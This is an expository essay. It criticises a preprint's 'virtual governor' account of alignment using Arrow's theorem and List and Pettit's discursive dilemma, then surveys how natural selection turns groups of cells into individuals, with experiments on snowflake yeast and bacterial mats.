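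A shared signal doesn't guarantee a single objective either. *Feedback-Coupled Memory Systems* (2026) models a system in which a global signal reaches each agent only as a local incentive, such as a price or a penalty. In general, the model has no single quantity, dependent only on the system's current state, that all the incentives act to reduce. For example, a cheap brand may want its packaging to look like the market leader's, while the leader wants to look different. Each firm's redesign gives the other a reason to change, so the redesigns continue indefinitely. Both firms respond sensibly to what they see in the shops, but the pair isn't working toward any particular design. The two producers are a special case, since their incentives do line up with one quantity, the total cost.

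If "coordinated" means behaving as if in pursuit of one objective, then the preprint's claim that coordinated systems have a governing objective is true by definition. The two brands could then be excluded as uncoordinated, but the claim would not help us predict which systems will behave that way.

A part seems to need some source of information about the others, at least when its correct action depends on what they are doing and nobody could have foreseen the disturbance. These conditions apply to a generator but not to a clerk with a half-empty shelf.

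Even the narrower claim applies only to parts that don't know the goal. People passing buckets toward a fire know it and can act on it directly. The preprint nevertheless concludes that the question of whom AI systems will be aligned to is "always answered by a virtual governor". This doesn't follow for any AI system that can represent the goals of the institution it works in, because such a system doesn't meet the preprint's own condition.

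### Arrow's dictator is one of the members

The preprint supports its thesis with Arrow's impossibility theorem, the main result of the 1950 paper. Arrow asked whether any procedure could turn individuals' rankings of some options into a consistent ranking for society. Majority voting can't always do so. In his example, three voters rank disarmament, cold war and hot war. The first ranks them in that order. The second prefers cold war, then hot war, then disarmament, and the third prefers hot war, then disarmament, then cold war. Two voters prefer disarmament to cold war, two prefer cold war to hot war, and two prefer hot war to disarmament, so the majority's preferences form a cycle.

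The theorem shows that the problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets it out, no procedure can satisfy all of the following conditions, except in the very simplest cases:

- It accepts any consistent rankings that people might have.
- It always produces a consistent social ranking, never a cycle.
- If everyone strictly prefers one option to another, so does society (the Pareto condition).
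- Society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two.
- There is no dictator, meaning an individual whose strict preferences society always follows.

*Alignment Is to a Virtual Governor* interprets Arrow's theorem to mean that collective preferences are guaranteed to be rational only if the group behaves as if a single ordering determined them. It equates this ordering with what social choice theorists call a dictator, and then describes the virtual governor as a distributed "dictator" encoded in the signals. This confuses two of the theorem's conditions. Arrow requires every acceptable procedure to produce a single consistent ordering, whereas a dictator is a particular member who gets their way whatever the others want. If the theorem applied to a planarian and the worm had a dictator, one cell's preferences would determine the anatomy, which is the opposite of the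 preprint's view.

A group can have a single ordering without a dictator if its procedure gives up one of the other conditions. Under the Borda count, for example, voters give each option points according to its rank, and the totals always produce a ranking, perhaps with ties. But moving a third option up or down on voters' ballots can reverse the group's ranking of the other two.

Arrow's theorem doesn't apply to the two producers either, but for a different reason. Arrow's procedures use only rankings, because he thought it made no sense to add one person's utility to another's. The producers' costs are amounts of money, and the market's objective is the sum of those costs. The theorem therefore doesn't show that the market needs a dictator or a virtual governor.

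Arrow's word "imposed" fits the biological cases better. *A Difficulty in the Concept of Social Welfare* concludes that, without comparisons of utility between people, the only satisfactory methods of combining a wide range of individual rankings are "either imposed or dictatorial". An imposed preference is one that society has regardless of what its members want. Arrow linked such rankings to the old belief in an objective social good, which people had used to justify government by religious or secular elites. If cells have preferences at all, an anatomical setpoint looks imposed on them.

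### Whether parts can refuse the signal

The preprint describes participation in a governor's plan as "incentivized, not obligatory". Its best evidence is prices, which stay informative because people can disagree with them. A trader who thinks copper is too cheap can buy some and profit if the price rises. The preprint contrasts such incentives with coercion, but the taxes it recommends for steering an economy are compulsory. The taxed producer in the example can choose how many units to make, but not whether to pay 3 on each. A household that thinks bread is overpriced can buy less of it, but still needs food.

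Cells have less freedom than that, by Levin's own account. In his 2022 article, Levin wrote that communication through gap junctions is "binding", because once a junction is open, the cell is subject to whatever comes in from its neighbour. The neighbour can then change the cell's state. According to *Biology, Buddhism, and AI*, properly coupled cells also can't hide information from each other. It is a stretch to call the neighbour's influence an incentive, because an agent can weigh an incentive against its other reasons for acting, while an ion that arrives through a gap junction alters the cell that would do the weighing.

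Junctions can close, which counts in the preprint's favour. Levin's earlier article *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* describes them as "highly regulatable valves" through which cells share their electrical state selectively. It also holds that the agents inside a larger agent keep selves of their own only to the extent that they restrict what flows in from their neighbours. So perhaps a cell takes part voluntarily as long as it could close the valve. But *Bioelectric networks* notes that the valves are sensitive to voltage, which neighbours can change. What comes through a junction can therefore help determine whether the junction stays open, so the cell may not have much control over it.

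Cancer cells are the preprint's example of cells that do leave. Levin attributes the closing of their junctions to cancer-promoting genes and carcinogens, so leaving looks more like something that happens to the cell than a choice. Even if it were a choice, it would give the cell little bargaining power, because the cell almost always dies with the body.

People can be anywhere between the trader's position and the cell's. Someone who sees a price can doubt it and act on the doubt. A recruit who comes to care about the regiment can still go home when the term of service ends, but the army has changed what the recruit wants to do then.

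## How a group's decisions come apart from its members' judgments

Generators on a grid and shoppers in a market can serve an overall objective without having information about it. Members of a court or committee know what they are deciding and can discuss it for as long as they like. But the group can still reach a view that most or all of them reject, even when they all reason well and vote honestly.

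The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit (2002), in *Aggregating Sets of Judgments*, take an example from contract law. Three judges must decide whether a defendant is liable for breach of contract. The law makes the defendant liable only if there was a valid contract and the defendant's behaviour breached it. The judges think as follows:

| | Valid contract? | Breach? | Liable? |
|---|---|---|---|
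| Judge 1 | Yes | No | No |
| Judge 2 | No | Yes | No |
| Judge 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Each judge's views are consistent, but the majority's are not. The defendant wins if the court votes directly on liability, but loses if it votes on the two conditions and then applies the law to the results.

The legal scholars Lewis Kornhauser and Lawrence Sager drew attention to such cases in 1986, and lawyers came to call the problem the doctrinal paradox. *The Common Structure of Paradoxes in Aggregation Theory* (2014) finds earlier versions in works from 1922 and 1952. Pettit calls the general problem the discursive dilemma, because it can arise whenever people discuss connected questions and decide them together.

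### A conclusion that everyone rejects

In List and Pettit's second example, unlike in the court, no member of the group agrees with the conclusion that the premises support. Three workers who own their company are deciding whether to give up a pay rise to buy a guard against electrocution. They agree that they should give up the rise only if the danger is serious, the guard would work and each of them could bear the loss of pay.

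| | Serious danger? | Effective guard? | Bearable loss? | Give up the rise? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worker 1 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Worker 2 | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Worker 3 | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

Each premise passes by two votes to one, but each worker rejects a different premise, so all three oppose giving up the pay rise. If the chair takes a show of hands on each premise and derives the decision from the results, the company will give up the pay rise, even though nobody has lied or made a mistake in reasoning.

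The same thing happens when one good reason is enough to justify a decision. Suppose a convicted person should get a retrial if the first trial used inadmissible evidence or the police forced a confession. One judge accepts only the first ground, another accepts only the second, and the third accepts neither. Two judges favour a retrial, but each ground loses by two votes to one.

### Why changing the voting rule doesn't help

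Majority voting might simply be the wrong rule for such cases. List and Pettit proved that the problem is much more general. Their theorem covers any group of two or more people who have to judge two separate claims, the claim that both are true and the claim that they are not both true. It assumes that each person's own judgments are rational. They answer every question, never contradict themselves and accept whatever follows from what they have accepted. The theorem is that no rule can guarantee group judgments with these same qualities while meeting three conditions:

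- The rule works for any combination of views that rational members might hold (universal domain).
- It gives all members equal weight, so swapping their views around changes nothing (anonymity).
- It treats all propositions alike. The group's judgment on a proposition depends only on who accepts that proposition, and the same pattern of support always gets the same answer (systematicity).

The proof assumes a rule that treats members equally and propositions alike. Under such a rule, whether the group accepts a proposition can depend only on how many members accept it. So if two propositions have equally many supporters, the group must accept both or reject both. In the judges' case, two judges accept that the contract was valid, two accept that the defendant breached it, and two accept that these two things are not both true. The court must therefore accept all three claims or reject all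 three. If it accepts them all, it contradicts itself. If it rejects them all, it also contradicts itself, because rejecting the third claim commits it to the first two.

This extends to larger groups with an odd number of members if we add people in pairs, one who accepts both of the original claims and one who accepts neither. Each pair adds one supporter to each of the three claims, so the claims still have equal support. The failure is simpler in a group with an even number of members, which can split evenly between a claim and its denial and must then accept both or neither.

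This argument doesn't depend on majority voting, so a two-thirds rule fails as well. According to *Arrow-Type Impossibility for Genuinely Modal Judgments* (2026), Franz Dietrich and Christian List later proved a result that connects this theorem with Arrow's. Their result is, roughly, that a rule that decides each proposition independently makes one member a dictator in a broad class of logics that includes Arrow's framework.

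The theorem is only as important as its conditions, and Alexander and Morley (2021), in *Accounting for groups*, deny that these conditions naturally describe groups. Systematicity is the easiest condition to doubt. Liability follows from a court's other findings, so it isn't obvious why the court should settle it in the same way as those findings. List and Pettit admit that systematicity is demanding.

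### What each way out costs

Groups do reach consistent decisions, so they must give something up. If the three judges vote only on liability, the court reaches the verdict most of them favor but can't explain it. An explanation has to name the condition for liability that was not met, and the judges who agree on the verdict would name different ones.

If the judges vote only on the premises, the court can explain its verdict, but most of the judges reject that verdict. They also have to agree on which propositions are the premises. List and Pettit point out that one person's premise may be another's conclusion. For instance, someone who is sure that the company can't afford the guard may reason backward and conclude that the danger must be tolerable.

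A group can also fix an order of questions and let its earlier answers settle the later ones. In the judges' case, whoever sets the order can choose among three sets of findings without changing anyone's mind. If the judges vote first on the contract and the breach, their answers imply that the defendant is liable. If they vote first on the contract and liability, their answers imply that there was no breach, and if they vote first on the breach and liability, that there was no valid contract.

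Deferring to one member gives consistent answers, but it treats the members unequally and makes no use of what the others know. List and Pettit describe a milder version, in which someone has authority only when the votes conflict and the members can appeal. They think company directors have roughly this role, with a shareholder revolt as the final appeal.

Some rules are designed to stay closer to everyone's views. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes "distance-based" procedures, which researchers borrowed from work on merging conflicting bodies of information. Such a procedure selects the consistent set of judgments that requires the fewest changes to the members' votes. In the case of the three judges, adopting any one judge's complete set of views means changing four votes, so the three sets tie and the court needs a tie-breaker.

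A group can avoid contradictions by requiring a larger majority, if it can tolerate leaving some questions open. With k propositions, any threshold above (k − 1)/k is enough. The judges have three propositions, so each would need more than two-thirds of the votes, which in a court of three means all of them. Since they aren't unanimous on any proposition, they would decide nothing. The workers have four propositions and would also need unanimity. They are unanimous only in rejecting the sacrifice, so they would reject it without taking a position on why. That seems a sensible result for them, but a group that often needs to act could not make decisions this way.

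A group doesn't need such a rule if its members can stand in a row so that, on every proposition, those who accept it are all on one side of those who reject it. If the group has an odd number of members, the majority then always agrees with the person in the middle, whose views are consistent. Discussion might bring a group closer to this pattern, but it can't guarantee it.

List and Pettit make clear that the theorem also concerns only yes-or-no judgments. Suppose that each worker is right about each question 70% of the time, that their errors are independent, and that the premises are unrelated and each had a 50% chance of being true before the vote. A two-to-one vote for each premise then makes it 70% likely, but the chance that all three are true is 0.7³, or about 34%. A group using these figures could consistently consider each premise probably true and the conclusion probably false.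 If the workers were right 90% of the time, the chance that all three premises are true would be about 73%, and the premise vote would probably have reached the right answer. Using degrees of confidence therefore removes much of the puzzle, but courts still have to decide whether people are liable, and the workers still have to decide whether to buy the guard.

### When past decisions become premises

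Members of many groups could back the same policies for different reasons and vote only on the policies, without ever discussing the reasons. Pettit (2003), in *Groups with Minds of Their Own*, argues that such groups will still face the dilemma, because their past decisions become premises for later ones.

He imagines a political party with three members. In March it votes not to raise taxes, and in June it votes to spend more on defence. In September it has to decide whether to spend more on everything else. One member would pay for more defence by cutting other spending, another would cut defence to spend more elsewhere, and the third would raise taxes and spend more on both. Each member's plan is workable, but majorities oppose higher taxes, support more defence spending and support more spending on everything else. If the party follows all three majorities and has ruled out borrowing,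 it commits itself to spending money it doesn't have.

Pettit thinks that a group with a purpose can't let its judgments conflict. Actions based on conflicting judgments won't all serve the purpose, and neither members nor outsiders will take the group seriously. The group can sometimes revoke an earlier decision, but if it did so whenever a new majority wanted something else, nobody could rely on its decisions. So it must sometimes stand by its earlier judgments even when its members now disagree with them. By contrast, when a poll finds that the public wants lower taxes and more of every kind of spending, nobody holds the public to account for the contradiction, because the public never undertook to be consistent.

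This is an answer to the philosopher Anthony Quinton, who argued in the 1970s that groups have beliefs only metaphorically. On his view, saying that the working class is determined to resist a law means that all or most workers are. That translation fails for the three worker-owners, because the company judges that they should give up the rise and none of them thinks so. Pettit adds that the same holds for intentions. The chair can truthfully announce that the company intends to give up the rise when no member yet intends to do anything about it.

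List and Pettit developed the argument in their book *Group Agency* (2011). Moen sets it out in *Eliminating Group Agency* (2021) in order to reject it. List and Pettit recommend relaxing systematicity, so that a group can keep its judgments consistent by overriding its members on some questions. Two groups whose members hold identical views can then reach different judgments because they use different rules. List and Pettit conclude that one can't understand what such a group will do from its members' attitudes alone, and that the group is an agent with attitudes of its own. Their test for agency is Dennett's intentional stance.

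### Whether it is only a rule that the members chose

A sceptic can accept every vote in these examples and still deny that the group has a mind. The workers agreed to vote on premises, voted, and had somebody work out what followed. They can change the rule if they dislike the result. On this view, "the company believes" is just a short way of describing this arrangement.

Pettit accepts part of this. He says that anyone who copied all the members' judgments and their dispositions to accept a procedure would also have copied all the group's judgments. Pettit (2023) lists individuals' acquiescence as one of five elements of group agency. He also calls groups persons only of a "bloodless, bounded, and crudely robotic variety", with no perception or feelings. But he denies that a group's view on a question has to match its members' views on that question.

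That much seems right, but it is a weak basis for calling a group an agent. A restaurant's average rating can be 3.7 stars although no customer gave it 3.7, and nobody takes that average to be the opinion of a separate agent. Likewise, an observer who knows the rule and the workers' views on the premises can predict the chair's announcement without attributing any beliefs to the company. The example refutes Quinton's translation, but by itself it doesn't show that the stance improves on a forecast from the members alone, as the test requires.

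Pettit's party is a stronger example of group agency. Its published promises are a better guide to its policy in September than a survey of its members, and the promises will still be informative after half the members have left. The group's earlier judgments help to explain its later ones, much as a person's do. The persistence of a commitment is therefore better evidence of group agency than the fact that no member believes in it.

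A group's judgment can be real even if it can be revoked, since people change their minds too. But it matters who can revoke it and how hard that is. Three workers who find that they all oppose a decision can drop it over lunch, and a judgment that is so easy to drop explains very little. Dropping it would be harder if they had to give reasons to an outside body, because each would name a different premise as false. The party would have to break a public promise to revoke its judgment. A single shareholder in a large company usually can't change its procedures and can only sell the shares.

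Pettit counts members as endorsing a procedure if they could leave or object to it, know this, and do neither. This standard is too weak when leaving is hard. An employee who stays to pay a mortgage hasn't endorsed the firm's decision procedure in the same sense as someone who voted for it. So "the members chose the rule" describes the three workers well, but not the many people who join an organisation long after others have written its rules.

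### Members who vote strategically

Moen objects that people won't vote as these examples require. In the workers' case, every premise passes by a single vote, so any worker could block the sacrifice by falsely voting against a premise that he or she accepts. All three must pass up this chance for the company to reach the conclusion they all reject.

Moen's own example is a committee deciding whether to give an academic a permanent post, for which the candidate must be both a good researcher and a good teacher. Member A thinks the candidate is good at both. B thinks the candidate is a good researcher but a bad teacher, and C thinks the reverse. If they vote honestly on research and teaching separately, the candidate gets the post. But if B and C care mainly about the outcome, B will also vote against the research and C will also vote against the teaching, and the candidate will be rejected,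 as in a direct vote on the post. If B and C instead care mainly about what the committee says about research and teaching, they have a reason to misreport their view of the post when the committee gives priority to the vote on the post. The candidate then gets the post whether the committee gives priority to that vote or to the votes on research and teaching. Moen concludes that the members' preferences control the group's judgments, whichever rule it uses.

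The objection works well for small committees whose members know how the others will vote, as Moen assumes they do. It has less force when members don't know that, or care more about getting each answer right than about the outcome. Strategic voting also doesn't make the group's judgments match its members' beliefs. When B and C vote for the outcome they want, the committee officially finds the candidate bad at both research and teaching, although most of its members think the opposite on each question. Moen counts this in his favour, since an agent's beliefs are supposed to follow the evidence. He argues in *Redundant Group Agency* that treating groups as agents won't help explain or predict such false beliefs.

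He is right about that one meeting, and an observer should study B and C. But if the committee must later treat similar candidates consistently, its false finding could affect cases in which B and C have no interest, perhaps after both have left. Someone predicting those decisions would need to know what the committee found, and would gain little from knowing that two former members didn't believe it.

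### A rejected judgment may do no harm

Whether a group's judgment harms its members is separate from whether any of them believe it. The two judges who think the defendant is not liable may regret a verdict of liability, but they don't have to pay the damages.

The workers bear the cost of their decision, but it could still be good for all of them. Each agreed that the sacrifice would be worth making if the danger were serious, the guard effective and the loss bearable. If all three premises are true, each worker is wrong about one of them and will benefit from a decision he or she opposed. But if Worker 3 can't manage without the pay rise, the decision harms Worker 3, no matter how reasonable the procedure was.

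Conversely, if two of the workers vote to give the third all the night shifts, the company harms that worker by acting on a judgment most of its members sincerely hold.

But even if the guard saves all three workers' lives, an honest vote on the premises gave them less control over their pay than a direct vote on the sacrifice would have.

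## How natural selection turns groups into individuals

The members of a company can, at least in principle, rewrite its rules, but the cells of a salamander work together without ever having agreed to any. Their distant ancestors lived alone and divided whenever they could, yet the cells of a regrowing leg stop dividing when the leg is finished. This is puzzling because natural selection favours whatever leaves the most descendants, and a cell that took from its group and gave nothing back would seem to leave the most.

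The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry gave the puzzle its modern form in *The Major Transitions in Evolution* (1995). They saw one pattern in events as different as the origin of complex cells and the origin of bodies: entities that could once replicate independently could later do so only as parts of something larger. Their list of eight transitions ended with human societies and language. *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life* recounts critics' objection that human societies don't fit the pattern. Many biologists now study a narrower class of events, transitions in individuality, in which a new kind of organism appears.

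*Major evolutionary transitions in individuality* (West, Fisher and colleagues, 2015) sets two conditions for a group to become an individual. The parts must be unable to reproduce outside the group, and there must be so little conflict among them that the group acts as a single organism. The honeybee meets both conditions. Social aphids have little conflict, but their queens can breed without the soldiers. *Melipona* bees need one another, but 5–14% of individuals wastefully compete to become queens. West and colleagues think humans meet neither condition. *Toward major evolutionary transitions theory 2.0* (Szathmáry, 2015) nevertheless keeps societies with language on its revised list of major transitions, which also includes new ways of storing and transmitting information.

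### Relatives and unlike partners

Szathmáry's revised theory adopts the biologist David Queller's distinction between fraternal and egalitarian transitions. In a fraternal transition, similar units stay together, as cells do in a body. At first they benefit from size alone, for example because a clump is harder to eat, and later they divide up the work. In an egalitarian transition, the units that combine are of different kinds and already do different things. The complex cells of animals and plants arose this way, when one single-celled organism took in another whose descendants became mitochondria, the structures that release energy from food.

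Shared genes limit conflict between the cells of a body. A skin cell has nearly the same genes as the body's eggs or sperm, so copies of its genes can reach the next generation even though the cell itself leaves no lasting descendants. This doesn't apply to mitochondria, which are not closely related to the cell around them. But mitochondria pass from a cell to its daughters, so if those in a cell are all alike, they can have more descendants only if the cell does. Bacteria that can spread to new hosts lose less by exhausting the old one. West and colleagues report that, in a range of bacterial lineages, the change from parasite to helpful partner went along with the loss of this ability to spread.

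The same problem arose among genes in the earliest cells. When each gene copied itself separately, a gene that copied faster could crowd out the others and ruin the cell. Once genes joined into a chromosome, they all copied together. Szathmáry calls the chromosome a "conflict-mediating institution".

*The first major transition* (2026) suggests that egalitarian transitions are even more common than fraternal ones, because it counts every symbiosis that benefits both partners. West and colleagues' conditions would exclude many of these symbioses. For instance, beans and their relatives house bacteria that supply them with nitrogen, but the plants can grow without the bacteria, and selection can favour bacteria that supply less.

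### Selection between groups and within them

Suppose there are two groups of 100 animals, one with 80 cooperators and the other with 20. The rest are defectors. A defector leaves 1 + 2p offspring, where p is the share of cooperators in its group, and a cooperator leaves 0.2 fewer. Every animal dies after reproducing.

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Both groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperators at the start | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
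| Offspring per cooperator | 2.4 | 1.2 | |
| Offspring per defector | 2.6 | 1.4 | |
| Cooperators among the offspring | 192 of 244 (78.7%) | 24 of 136 (17.6%) | 216 of 380 (56.8%) |

Cooperators' share falls within both groups, but their share of the whole population rises from 50% to about 57% because the group with more cooperators grows faster.

The geneticist George Price found an equation that separates the two effects. In the form that *The Price Equation Program* gives, it is

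Δp̄ = Cov(w, p) + E(wΔp)

Δp̄ is the change in the cooperators' overall share, and w is a group's growth divided by the average growth. The covariance measures how far groups with more cooperators outgrow the others. The last term is the average change in the cooperators' share inside the groups, weighted by each group's growth. Group 1 grew by a factor of 2.44 and Group 2 by a factor of 1.36. The average was 1.9, so their values of w are about 1.28 and 0.72. Selection between groups raises the cooperators' overall share by 8.5 percentage points and selection within groups lowers it by 1.7, for a net rise of 6.8.

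*Multilevel selection analysis of a microbial social trait* describes the same opposition in real swarming bacteria, where cooperation helps the population as a whole but cooperators lose to defectors within each colony. The cooperators' overall share can rise only if their proportion varies enough between colonies. If both groups in the example had started with 50 cooperators, the covariance would have been zero and the cooperators' share of each would have dropped to about 47%.

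Even with unequal groups, the cooperators' gain doesn't last if the groups just keep growing. Their overall share peaks at about 70% after five generations, falls below half by the sixteenth and then declines toward zero. By then nearly all the animals belong to Group 1, so selection between groups has almost no effect, while defectors keep increasing their share of Group 1.

Some process has to keep restoring the differences between groups. The animals could mix and form new groups each generation, provided that cooperators end up together often enough. Or the groups could reproduce, so that a cooperative group leaves many cooperative daughter groups. *The role of the ecological scaffold* explains that biologists call both processes "multilevel selection". In the first process, they measure a group's success by how well its members reproduce, and in the second, by how many new groups it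 leaves. A group has offspring the way an organism does only in the second process.

Price's equation doesn't by itself show what causes the differences between groups. Suppose tall animals can reach more leaves without affecting their neighbours. A group with more tall animals will leave more offspring, and the equation counts this as selection between groups, although living in a group has made no difference to any animal. For this reason, *Beyond formal equivalence* (2026) warns against inferring causes from the equation. In the example with cooperators, the between-group term does reflect a group effect, because each animal's success depends on the others.

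### Relatedness and the single-cell bottleneck

W. D. Hamilton approached the same problem through relatedness. Hamilton's rule predicts that selection will favour helping when

rB > C

where C is the cost to the helper, B is the benefit to those who receive the help, and r is how closely the helper is related to them. Full siblings have an r of ½. A gene that makes an animal give up one offspring can therefore spread if the sacrifice lets a sibling raise more than two extra.

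The rule also works for the two groups, if r measures how much more often cooperators live with cooperators than defectors do. The average cooperator belongs to a group that is 68% cooperators (counting itself), and the average defector to one that is 32% cooperators, so r is 0.36. Each cooperator adds 2 offspring across its group and gives up 0.2 of its own. Since 0.36 × 2 = 0.72 is more than 0.2, cooperation should spread, and it does. *Price's equation made clear* concludes that kin selection and group selection describe the same process in two ways, and that the decades-long dispute between their supporters was largely about nothing.

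The break-even value of r in this example is 0.1. If n randomly chosen founders start each group and multiply before anyone helps or cheats, r is 1/n. Cooperation then spreads only if there are fewer than ten founders. If animals mix at random into groups of 100, r is 0.01, which is far too low for cooperation to spread.

With one founder, r reaches 1, which is why it matters that a body grows from a single fertilised egg. This bottleneck also exposes cheats to natural selection. A mutation that makes cells stop cooperating may spread within one body, as in cancer, but if it gets into an egg, the body that grows from that egg will consist entirely of cheats.

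Costly cooperation can require groups to have very few founders. *Strong segregation promotes self-destructive cooperation* describes an experiment with microbes that destroy themselves by cooperating. These cooperators could persist only when groups started with an average of less than about 1.5 cells.

West and colleagues compared species and found the same dependence on how groups form. Permanent multicellularity has evolved only in lineages whose daughter cells stay together after division. In species whose separate cells gather into a group, such as slime moulds, the cells can still live alone. Insect colonies whose members can't breed without one another evolved only where mothers mated with one male for life or reproduced asexually. If its mother is monogamous, a young insect is as closely related to a full sibling as to its own offspring. It therefore passes on as many copies of its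 genes by raising either, and selection favours whichever option produces more young.

Cooperation can spread without producing a new individual. In the two groups, rB is more than three times C, but every defector still leaves more offspring than the cooperators around it. West and colleagues argue that a large benefit can't make up for low relatedness, because this conflict remains however large the benefit is. They think policing, in which members stop one another from cheating, played a limited part in most transitions among relatives.

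### Yeast that grow as snowflakes

Experimenters have watched groups take the first steps toward becoming individuals. In *Experimental evolution of multicellularity*, Ratcliff, Denison and colleagues (2012) started ten populations of single-celled baker's yeast from genetically identical cells. Each day they let the tubes stand for 45 minutes and moved only the bottom hundredth of the liquid to fresh food. After a week, they replaced the standing period with a quick spin in a centrifuge. Clumps sink faster than single cells, so they were more likely to survive. After 60 transfers, branching clusters shaped like snowflakes dominated all ten populations. These clusters were 34% fitter than single cells under selection for fast sinking and appeared to be about 10% less fit without it.

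A snowflake yeast cluster forms when daughter cells fail to separate from their mothers, which *Origins of multicellular evolvability in snowflake yeast* attributes to the loss of a single gene's function. When a branch breaks off to start a new cluster, all its cells descend from the one at its base. The new cluster has therefore been through a genetic bottleneck of one cell, even though it starts with many, and the yeast didn't need to evolve any defence against cheats for this to happen.

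Ratcliff and colleagues then tested whether selection was acting on the clusters. They took yeast that already formed snowflakes and gave them 5, 15 or 25 minutes to sink before each of 35 transfers. Yeast that had only 5 minutes evolved to sink about 20% faster than the others. Their clusters more than doubled in size before they first reproduced. The size at which a cluster reproduces is a trait of the cluster that a single cell doesn't have. Higher rates of early cell death also evolved, which helped clusters shed smaller offspring.

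Clustering has also evolved in other species and under other selection pressures. When other researchers repeated the settling experiment with a distantly related yeast, clusters appeared in all ten populations by the tenth round (*Synergistic cooperation promotes multicellular performance and unicellular free-rider persistence*). In *De novo origins of multicellularity in response to predation*, single-celled algae lived with predators for 50 weeks. Multicellular forms evolved in two of five populations and in none of the controls, and they stayed multicellular for four years after the predators were gone. Predation is a more natural pressure than a centrifuge, but it produced a less consistent result.

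In 2018 Ratcliff's laboratory began a much longer experiment, intended to run for decades. *De novo evolution of macroscopic multicellularity* (Bozdag, Zamani-Dahaj and colleagues, 2023) reports the first 600 daily transfers, or about 3,000 generations. The researchers started with yeast that already grew as snowflakes, and divided 15 populations equally among three kinds of metabolism. All five populations that couldn't use oxygen evolved clusters visible to the naked eye. In these populations, average cluster size rose from about 100 cells to about 450,000, and average cluster volume increased about 20,000-fold. The ten populations that used oxygen stayed microscopic, probably because competition for scarce oxygen kept the clusters small.

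Clusters this large would normally break apart as their cells pushed against one another. The cells first evolved to be longer, which let them pack more loosely. Later, the clusters' branches became so entangled that a cluster could hold together after individual cells had separated. To check that the yeast weren't sticking to unrelated clusters, Bozdag and colleagues grew red and green versions of one strain together. All 70 clusters they examined were a single colour. *Proteostatic tuning underpins the evolution of novel multicellular traits* reports a later result from this experiment. The protein Hsp90 helps other proteins fold, and changes in its effects on them can give clusters new traits that are heritable and useful.

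Yeast groups that form when cells gather from their surroundings become large much more easily than snowflake yeast, whose groups each grow from a single founding cell. *Evolutionary consequences of nascent multicellular life cycles* compared the two and found that gathered groups probably need only stickier cells to get bigger. Growing from a single founder is therefore a slow way to become large, but it keeps conflict between cells low while selection improves the group. The comparison was too short to show how the two kinds of group would evolve in the long run.

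Snowflake yeast largely meet West and colleagues' condition that there be little conflict within the group, but largely fail their condition that its members depend on one another. When Ratcliff and colleagues used an enzyme to separate a cluster into single cells, each cell grew into a new cluster, so none of them needed the others the way a liver cell needs the heart.

### Bacteria that reproduce through their cheats

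The yeast avoided cheating almost by accident. In *Life cycles, fitness decoupling and the evolution of multicellularity*, Hammerschmidt, Rose and colleagues (2014) studied a group that constantly produces cheats. When the bacterium *Pseudomonas fluorescens* grows in still broth, mutants appear that make a glue and form a mat at the surface, where there is oxygen. Making glue uses resources, and new mutants soon arise that don't make it but still benefit from the mat. Eventually these cheats become so common that the mat collapses.

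The experimenters used the cheats as the mats' means of reproduction. Each mat had six days to grow, during which it had to stay intact and produce some cheats. The experimenters then grew the cheats on their own for three days, until some of their descendants had mutated back to making glue. They used one of these descendants to start the next mat. In a trial with 120 lines of mats, all the lines had died out by the sixth generation, mostly because the mats produced too few cheats in time.

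For the main experiment, Hammerschmidt and colleagues arranged 120 lines in 15 populations of eight. Whenever a line died out, they replaced it with a surviving line from the same population, which made the lines compete. After ten generations, every population still had living lines. The evolved lines left more new mats than their ancestors did, but each mat contained fewer cells.

The most successful line had evolved a genetic switch. One mutation raised the mutation rate and made a run of seven identical DNA letters in a second gene especially likely to gain or lose a letter. Gaining a letter turned glue production off, and losing it turned production back on. Cheats, which had at first threatened the mat, became a stage in its life cycle, rather like an animal's eggs and sperm.

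Hammerschmidt and colleagues also ran a version in which a glue-making cell founded each new mat directly and the cheats played no part in reproduction. These groups also had a single-cell bottleneck, but they didn't evolve the switch, and their mats didn't become more successful while cell numbers shrank. In a later experiment, reported in *Meta-population structure and the evolutionary transition to multicellularity*, Rose, Hammerschmidt and colleagues let cells from different lines compete during the cheats' phase. This favoured traits that made cells grow well at the expense of traits that helped the group. The bottleneck evidently works best when the lines also stay apart while they are spreading.

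### Whether group fitness separates from cell fitness

The evolutionary biologist Richard Michod had predicted results like these. He argued that during a transition, "group fitness becomes decoupled from the fitness of its lower-level components", because cooperation and controls on conflict transfer fitness from the cells to the group. Hammerschmidt and colleagues interpreted the results from their mats this way.

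Bourrat, Doulcier and colleagues (2022), in *Tradeoff breaking as a model of evolutionary transitions in individuality*, argue that the fitness of cells and the fitness of groups can't diverge. Hammerschmidt and Rose, who worked on the original experiment, were coauthors. If a population's groups contain a million cells on average, and that average holds steady while the number of groups doubles every week, then the number of cells must also double every week. Bourrat and colleagues prove that cells and groups multiply at the same rate whenever the mix of group sizes is stable, provided that one counts both over the same period and in the same conditions. The original experiment counted new mats over a full life cycle, but cells only during the six days in which a mat grew.

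A cell's fitness can mean how fast it multiplies inside a group, how fast it would multiply alone, or how fast its descendants increase over many generations of groups. Only the last must equal the group's fitness. How fast a cell multiplies inside the group is the right measure for predicting whether a mutant cell will take over a body. How fast it would multiply alone gives some information about its single-celled ancestors.

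Bourrat and colleagues prefer to look at trade-offs between traits. Most of the evolved mats lasted better but contained fewer cells, as though they had to give up one for the other. Two lines lasted better without losing cells, and Bourrat and colleagues think that escaping a trade-off like this is a better sign of a transition. Some bacteria offer a clearer example. Photosynthesis releases oxygen, which disables the enzyme these bacteria use to capture nitrogen from the air. Some single-celled species do one job by day and the other at night, but species that grow as chains of cells can do both at once in different cells.

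The arithmetic in this objection seems right, and it removes the mysterious idea that fitness flows from cells to groups. Still, if a cell would do worse alone than its ancestors did, the difference shows how much the cell now stands to lose by leaving, even though it doesn't explain why the group evolved.

### Groups that compete before they can reproduce

The experimenters helped these groups a great deal by keeping mats in separate tubes, choosing one cell to found each new mat and replacing the lines that failed. In nature, selection can act on groups as individuals only if the groups differ from one another, reproduce and resemble their parent groups. The earliest clumps of cells could hardly have done this reliably, and selection between reproducing groups can't explain how groups first came to reproduce.

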